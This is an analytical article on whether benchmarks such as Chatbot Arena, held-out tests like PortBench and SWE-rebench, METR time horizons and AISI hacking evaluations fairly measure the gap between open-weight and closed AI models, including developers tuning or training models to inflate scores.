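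The size of this benefit is in dispute. The paper's simulation figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on arena data, found a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The standard error given earlier, about 6.3 points with 3,000 votes, supports LMArena's figure, since the luckiest of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high on average. A 14-point lead implies a 52% chance of winning instead of 50%, and new votes after release would gradually remove the advantage.

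However, real variants differ in more than luck. Cohere entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that it considered similarly strong, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. This is a good defense if the winning variant is more useful in general, but not if it only suits the tastes of arena voters. New votes would not reveal the difference, because the variant would keep its advantage either way. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked the site to state how many variants a developer had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored, which would help readers judge the winner's advantage.

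Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the arena's data, open-weight models 29.7%, and models with fully open code and data 8.9%. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt the arena sends to it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

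The arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. The site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones.

LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests. The paper's total for the two open groups is close, at 38.6%, so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about whether the policy was fair. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for users. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test private variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025.

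**The training experiment.** To find out what arena data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times. The amount of training was the same each time, but the share of arena data differed. They then compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the results, in percent:

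| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that arena data would double a model's win rate on the arena itself. Reiter's summary describes the process as doubling arena scores, which is more than the experiment showed.

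MMLU is also a poor test of whether the training helped in other ways. The arena data may have taught the model to write better answers to open-ended questions, which is useful outside the arena but wouldn't improve its multiple-choice score. Conversations from another source would have been a better test. The experiment still shows that a developer with plenty of arena data can gain a large advantage on similar prompts. Singh and colleagues did not establish how much the closed developers had trained on such data, so the closed models' lead may be inflated by an unknown amount.

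A retired model's rating reflects the prompts people were sending before it left the arena. English prompts fell from more than 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at other languages might now deserve a higher rating. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often. This corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would do on newer prompts.

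### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an arena score that put it in second place. The score came from a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned to appeal to voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

The arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized. The arena published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to examine and promised to change its rules. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who later said that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down".

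In November 2026 the released Maverick ranked 260th, just behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before Maverick. The case shows how far tuning for voters can raise a model's rank. It also complicates the view that the arena disadvantages open-weight developers, since the company with the most private variants in Singh and colleagues' count was preparing an open-weight release.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A developer that wants a score at launch from an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the released model available for at least 30 days. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough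 people have voted on the public version.

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and says it usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. But developers can still test several private variants, and the rules don't require them to disclose how many they tried or how the others scored. Readers can best protect themselves by waiting for the preliminary label to disappear and checking that the name on the leaderboard matches the downloadable weights.

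### The open-closed gap since 2023

The first three rows below come from Stanford HAI, which used style-controlled ratings. The last row comes from the Arena table that includes licenses and margins of error.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Closed leader's advantage, in points | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
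| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 (20th overall) | 39 | 56% |

The near-tie in August 2024 ended when closed developers released stronger models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It isn't clear that open models have regained ground since March 2026. The gap went from 49 points to 39 in November, but that change could be chance. The leader's November rating had a margin of error of 10 points and Kimi K3's had a margin of 4, so the gap between them is uncertain by about 11 points either way. All of the top 15 models on November 22 were closed.

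These gaps look small partly because of how votes work. Imagine voters who can always recognize a correct answer, and who choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. If model A succeeds on a share *p*ᴬ of the tasks and model B on a share *p*ᴮ, A's expected win rate is

½ + (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ)/2

Even if every voter judged perfectly, a model that solved 11 percentage points more of the tasks than its opponent would win only about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 39 rating points.

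Real voters seem to separate the models even less. In the November table, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 22 points, an expected win rate of 53%. On Amazon's private software tasks, where Opus 5.5 was about 27 percentage points ahead, perfect voters would choose it about 63% of the time, giving it a lead of 95 rating points. The arena's prompts mostly differ from Amazon's tasks, so both results can be right, but anyone relying on the arena rating would badly underestimate the gap in software engineering.

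OpenAI's highest-rated model on the arena had 1,485 points, the same as K3.1 Pro. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the leaderboard since September, was 22 percentage points ahead of K3.1 Pro on Amazon's tasks.

The gap between open and closed models varies across other tests of correctness. In Stanford HAI's figures from early 2026, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.4 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, where the leading scores are close together, and by 5.1 points on a test of calling software tools. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The arena is useful for choosing a model for everyday chat, but its ratings don't show the size of any of these gaps.

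Arena has begun to measure results as well as preferences. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on what happens during real tasks, including whether commands fail and how often users have to correct the agent. In October Arena changed how it counts failed commands because it had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. The change shifted many models' scores.

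## Private and newly written tests

An arena gets new prompts every day, but it records only which answer people prefer. In a held-out test, the tester marks answers right or wrong, and either keeps the tasks secret or writes them after the developer has finished training the model.

### What protects each kind

A private test keeps its tasks off the web, so crawlers can't collect them and the tester can reuse them for years to compare old models with new ones. This protection weakens whenever an outsider sees the tasks. To test a closed model, the tester normally has to send the tasks to the developer's API, which gives the developer the questions but not the answer key.

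The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) began its *AI Technology Evaluation* program in July 2026. The program runs voluntary tests on hidden data in a closed-off environment. The first three tasks announced are in image analysis, so the program can't yet settle claims about language models.

A model can't have memorized a task written after its training ended, and the tester can publish everything for others to check. However, outsiders often know when a model came out but not when its training data ended. A new task can also closely resemble an old one. Once the tasks are public, later models may train on them, so the tester needs a steady supply of new ones.

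Neither method prevents test-task training, since a developer only needs to know what kind of tasks to expect.

### SWE-rebench and the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

SWE-rebench collects recent changes that programmers have proposed to public software projects, and turns them into tasks for AI agents. A model reads the description of a problem, edits the code and has to pass all the project's tests. AI-Radar reports the results for 48 tasks from January 2026, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives those for 57 tasks in the February round. These are the scores of five models that appear in both, in percent:

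| Model | Weights | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | closed | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | open | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | open | 39.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | open | 40.0 | 54.4 |

On SWE-rebench, GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 9.6 points in January and by 2.5 in February, so someone who saw only the February table could have announced that open models had caught up. Chance in the choice of tasks could explain the whole change. With 48 tasks, the gap between two models has a standard error of up to about 7 points, even if their results have a correlation of 0.5. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists standard errors of only one or two points for the January scores. Those are too small to include variation from the choice of tasks, and probably measure only how much a model's score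 varies from run to run.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. When Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, it solved 52.9% of the January tasks in an average attempt, but 70.8% at least once in five attempts. SWE-rebench warns that reporting only an agent's best run overstates its ability. Reasoning effort can make an even larger difference. In SWE-rebench's December 2025 round, the larger gpt-oss model solved nearly twice as many tasks at high effort as at its standard setting.

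Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the January tasks were not newer than every model in the table. They were probably newer than Opus 4.6's training data, but readers can't verify that. The projects were older, so models may have trained on much of the surrounding code.

Competitions also provide new tasks. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by Cline, which makes a coding agent, reports a test of eight models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its run cost about a 140th as much as Claude Fable 5's. This is strong evidence that a cheap open model can solve hard new problems. But Cline notes that frontier models had already achieved perfect scores, so two models can both win gold with scores 12 points apart.

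### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses both public and secret tests. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading open-weight model. In DeepSeek's published results, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks and considered two of them held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. It gives a model a working command-line tool and asks for the same tool in another programming language, and the score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a limited number of outside parties may have seen. These are the scores on eight of the nine, in percent:

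| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
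| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five public science and mathematics tests and trailed by one point on the other. It trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out tests. The gap was also large on the ninth benchmark, a public hacking test, so whether a test was held out can't fully explain V4 Pro's uneven results.

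CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores can be compared with each other but not with official scores, because CAISI averages the tasks differently. A reader of the LessWrong study discussed below pointed out that GPT-5.5's official score was 85%, while CAISI's was 79%. Comparing V4 Pro's 46% with the official score would widen the gap by six points.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described its coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. In July CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. CAISI gave every model the same token budget on that test, so Z.ai's condition about token use doesn't explain the result. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2,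 which came out in December 2025.

This table compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8. The last two columns give GLM-5.2's lead in percentage points and the standard error of that lead, calculated from CAISI's errors for the two scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | +0.5 | 2.8 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74.5 | 79.5 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
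| SWE-bench Verified | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | −11.8 | 2.5 |
| PortBench | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | −19.0 | 6.0 |

The two models are level on GPQA-Diamond, but GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind on PortBench. The 95% confidence interval for the PortBench gap is about 7 to 31 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. A company choosing a model to rewrite software would make a serious mistake by relying on the GPQA-Diamond scores.

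### The LessWrong study

CAISI tested a few models on a few benchmarks. A study posted on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, looked for the same pattern in 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. It found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Håvard Ihle (2026), an AI researcher who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, announced the study on May 28.

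The study sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the lag between the release of the first closed model to cross it and the release of the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. If these were the first closed and open models to cross a threshold, the lag is 4.3 months. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts them once. This produced about 110 measurements.

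Each lag is measured at the open model's release. The 8 to 10 months are therefore how old closed models were when open models recently reached their scores. They aren't a forecast of how long open models will take to reach today's best closed scores.

Few benchmarks test every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold earlier. The researchers overruled some of its judgments, always to accept a measurement it had rejected. When a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40% on the official ARC-AGI-2 test, Ihle agreed that this would probably add one lag of about five months and another of eight to nine, and said that such scores could affect the results. CAISI's score for V4 Pro was not included because CAISI had run the test under different conditions.

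Some of the difference between the lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones may come from who ran the tests rather than from whether the tests were private. An independent evaluator ran all the models under the same conditions on only three of the nine public benchmarks. The other six relied at least partly on scores that developers or users submitted. On one of those six, Humanity's Last Exam, every open model that was first to cross a threshold had a self-reported score. If developers tend to report favorable results, open models will seem to cross public thresholds earlier than they did.

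Luck can also affect the lag. The first model to cross a threshold is often one whose score happened to come out high. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early and the lag looks longer. Hosting faults, which the study also mentions, would make the lag look longer too.

The study suggests that open developers failed to remove all the benchmark questions from their training data, trained for the tests, or both. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to train for a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic its tasks. The LessWrong study also raises the possibility that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but its benchmarks can't test this.

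### Checking a test nobody can see

When a test is secret, readers have to trust the tester. Outsiders found several faults in the Open LLM Leaderboard because they could read its questions, code and outputs. If PortBench had a bug that rejected one model's correct programs, nobody outside CAISI could discover it in the same way. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report gave only a short one.

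Some checks don't require revealing the tasks. CAISI ran public benchmarks on the same open weights and published the scores, which others can try to reproduce. It also reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro, as it did for GLM-5.2, but this check can't detect a fault in PortBench's hidden tests.

A tester could also publish a few sample tasks and a cryptographic fingerprint of the rest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After retiring the test, the tester can release all the tasks so readers can confirm that they match the fingerprint. Results are also more credible when separate secret tests agree. On both Amazon's private software tasks and CAISI's PortBench, open models scored well behind closed models that they matched on public tests, although Amazon had its own model to sell.

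### A government testing foreign models

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the models it found lacking came from China. In its first assessment of DeepSeek, published in 2025, CAISI presented the models' shortcomings partly as a national security risk. A tester concerned with national security might choose benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly.

CAISI's best answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. If readers accept CAISI's word, that rules out running 30 tests and publishing the worst nine, but CAISI could still have chosen benchmarks it expected to favor American models. The commitment also doesn't cover how CAISI presents the results. One chart in the V4 Pro assessment sets the benchmarks DeepSeek reported beside a group of only those tests on which V4 Pro lagged. The full table is a fairer summary because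 it includes the near-ties in science and mathematics.

CAISI also published results that favored the Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics, which raised GLM-5.2's scores. Outside the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute reports running its own hacking tests on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But Britain is a close American ally, so a tester from a neutral country would be more persuasive.

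### Different tests or different skills

Secrecy may not explain the striking contrast between GPQA-Diamond and PortBench, because the tests also measure different skills. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, while PortBench requires long programming work. A model could be excellent at the first and mediocre at the second without having seen any leaked questions.

SWE-bench Verified is a better comparison for PortBench because it also tests software work. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 11.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 19.0 points on PortBench, which is private. The gap was 7.2 points wider on PortBench, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

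PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for a gap in percentage points. Comparing odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) partly corrects for this. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds were 6.8 (87.1/12.9) for Opus 4.8 and 3.0 (75.3/24.7) for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, they were 1.5 and 0.7. Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The comparison is rough because PortBench gives partial credit, but it suggests that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the private test as its public software score would predict.

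V4 Pro's results fit somewhat better with the suspicion of leaks or training for the test's tasks. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task were about 1.3 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 times on PortBench. But V4 Pro's PortBench score has a standard error of more than five points, so the wider gap there isn't strong evidence either.

The LessWrong study has the same difficulty. Open models lagged most on reasoning tests, but all three benchmarks in that category were private, so the lag could be due to the subject, the secrecy, or both. In Interconnects, Lambert notes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do. But he calls it naive to attribute the Chinese developers' success to overfitting, because their models are strong.

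A tester would need a public and a secret test set of the same kind and difficulty to measure the effect of secrecy alone. Whatever the reason, GLM-5.2 did not match Opus 4.8 at translating software between languages.

### Tests that closed developers have seen

Closed developers have more access to some private tests than open developers do. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles are sent to closed developers' APIs during testing, while open models usually receive them through other companies' servers. The two versions of FrontierMath and the two of ARC-AGI make up half of the LessWrong study's private benchmarks. If closed developers benefited from this access, their models crossed the study's thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the study overstates how far open models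 lag.

PortBench has a milder version of the problem. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so the tasks left its control only when it tested the American models. This doesn't mean OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the tasks. To do that, either company would have had to keep the requests, recognize them as a test and work out good solutions without the hidden test cases.

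The risk grows with repeated use, because a later model could learn from tasks sent to an earlier one. Testers can check for this by writing some new tasks for each round and comparing scores on the old and new tasks, as with GSM8K and GSM1k.

### Saturation is not a test for leaks

In their 2026 study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. They make a stronger claim in their slides, where they say that private test sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of tasks the sets contain. Because the study measured saturation rather than leaks, its findings don't necessarily undercut the case for secrecy.

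It calculated a saturation index from the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score)/standard error of the difference

The index is 1 if the top five models score the same, and about 0.0001 if the best and fifth-best scores are three standard errors apart. A leak can raise or lower the index. Suppose five models of equal ability each score 70%, and the standard error of a difference is five points. If one of them memorizes enough leaked answers to score 85%, the index falls from 1 to almost zero, and the benchmark looks less saturated. If all five memorize the answers, the index stays at 1.

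The index may also show nothing about the gap between open and closed models, because it uses only the top five scores, which may all belong to closed models.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true share of private tests that are saturated could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The study also compared the benchmarks at a single point in time, so it can't show that private and public tests saturate at the same speed.

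The finding is still a useful warning about relying on an old secret test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty and how closely the top scores cluster, along with the best score. They also found that larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, which is a reason to add tasks as well as keep them secret. Once every leading model passes a private test, an open model can tie for first without any leak, and the tie is as uninformative as a perfect score on SvelteBench.

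## Capabilities where equal scores hide a gap

By general measures, open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. But these measures combine many tests, so a model can do well on them despite a serious weakness in one area. The lag is closer to seven months on several tests of single abilities, though open models have led on a few others.

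### Long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *r*, and one mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of completing the task is *r*ⁿ. A small difference in *r* becomes a large one as the task gets longer:

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
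| 200 | 13% | 2% |

On a benchmark of 200 one-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy and one with 98% would look tied, because the one-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points. On a 100-step task, the better model succeeds nearly three times as often. It makes half as many mistakes, so it can handle tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success.

The formula is only a rough guide, since an agent can often notice a failed command and try something else. To test models on longer work, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that human experts have also done. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by how long an expert needs, runs each model six times per task, and fits a curve relating length to success. The length at which the curve passes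 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

If every step carried the same risk of failure, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at almost 12 hours for 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, which is about a tenth as long. Its success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk were constant, probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

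METR published its first result for an open model, DeepSeek-R1, in March 2025. It published results for DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, for gpt-oss in August, and for Kimi K2 Thinking in November. In a report on six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024.

Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes. A reader of the LessWrong study *how far behind are open models* noted that this put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on the same day as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the same tasks, about three times as long.

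METR's update log lists no other open model through May 2026, so this comparison is a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The K2 result may also be too low. To keep its tasks private, METR runs open models through outside hosts that agree not to store data, and such hosts sometimes run models badly.

Closed models have meanwhile become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If an open and a closed model both scored above 16 hours, METR's estimates could not reliably distinguish them.

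METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. When every model fails a task, their equal scores don't show whether one is more capable than another, and the same is true when every model gets full marks.

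**Running the model twice.** On LessWrong, louismegatron used METR's older data to argue that Chinese models could match the closed models of their time by attempting each task twice, and would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Attempts at the same task are far from independent, so a second attempt helps less than the overall success rate suggests. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model with this pattern succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. A second attempt raises that to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.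 Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked, which is easy if the task comes with automatic tests but may be difficult for a research report.

Retrying with a cheap model still makes sense when its answers are easy to check. But this doesn't make the models equal, because the user of the closed model can retry too.

A model that can keep working on a long task won't necessarily finish it correctly. Understanding AI cites Lambert as saying that Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the first open models able to use tools several hundred times in a row. But a model that gets each tool call right 99% of the time would get through 300 calls without a mistake only 5% of the time.

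The gap on long tasks may persist because developers gain little on short public benchmarks by raising reliability from 98% to 99%. Closed developers may also learn more from watching business customers use their agents. But Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap opens and closes in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. They consider agents the latest such advance, so open models' weakness on long tasks may be temporary.

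### Hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on short and long tasks in July 2026. The short set had 70 tasks at four levels. The easiest level had 18 tasks that a person with general technical skills could do, and the hardest had eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

For the longer tests, AISI built simulated corporate networks in which a model has to complete a chain of steps without help. One network has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times, and AISI counted how many steps it completed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these comparisons:

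| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| 32-step network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | about 7 months or more |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps on the network and then stalled, as we would expect if small differences add up over a long task. But AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

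AISI found that the lag had narrowed. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks its setup slightly understated the open models' ability because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

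In October, open models still trailed the frontier slightly in hacking. The leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, which combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Barry estimates from these scores that open models are six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

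AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their estimates of a four-month lag in July and a six- or seven-month lag in October don't show that the lag grew. Open models also aren't always weaker at hacking than they are overall. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, but on AISI's short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 was level with models from February 2026.

### Visual reasoning

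Many benchmarks in this field are text-only, so they can't test whether a model understands what it sees. Epoch AI tests this with 60 photos of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture. The model has to compare each photo with the assembly instructions and find the mistake. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) points out that this takes more than recognizing the objects. The model must work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and notice, for example, that a bracket faces the wrong way.

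The best score on the IKEA furniture assembly test rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. Epoch AI puts open-weight models about seven months behind, and DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* names Kimi K3 as the open model in question. If the best closed score had risen steadily by about five points a month, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of roughly 36 points. The same lag might mean a gap of only two or three points on a benchmark where scores had barely risen.

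The test has only 60 photos, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about five points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the photos show only three pieces of furniture. Astra was the fastest model, but it still needed about three minutes for a typical photo, which is slow for someone in the middle of assembling furniture.

Some leading open models could not be tested on images because they accept only text. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists text as the only input GLM-5.2 accepts, yet the model ranked third among all available models on the Intelligence Index in June 2026. A company that needed a model to read photographs or diagrams could not have learned from that rank that GLM-5.2 was unsuitable. Not all open models are limited to text; Kimi K3 also accepts images and video.

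### Abstract puzzles, facts and long documents

On ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few examples of colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowledge of science or programming helps little. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points on these puzzles, although the two scored nearly the same on science questions.

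The reader who raised CAISI's scores in the discussion of the LessWrong study said that the newest open model with an official score in May 2026 was Kimi K2.5, from January, and that it did worse than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. The official results may have overstated the lag because they didn't include newer open models such as V4 Pro.

Factual recall is harder to compare because one popular measure, the hallucination rate, doesn't measure how much a model knows. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know. In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 39% for the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

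Two models can have the same hallucination rate but know very different amounts. Suppose one answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 16 wrong and admits ignorance on 24. Another answers 30 correctly, gets 28 wrong and admits ignorance on 42. Both have a hallucination rate of 40%, but the first knows twice as many answers. The near-tie between Kimi and Claude is therefore not enough to show equal knowledge without the share of correct answers as well. Kimi's hallucination rate did improve a great deal from K2.5's 65%.

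A gap in factual recall may close slowly because models seem to learn facts mostly in pre-training, as the 2023 imitation experiment suggested. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so the largest open models no longer have an obvious handicap in how many facts they can store.

For long documents, developers usually advertise the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both accept up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. But a model that accepts a long contract may still overlook a clause in the middle of it.

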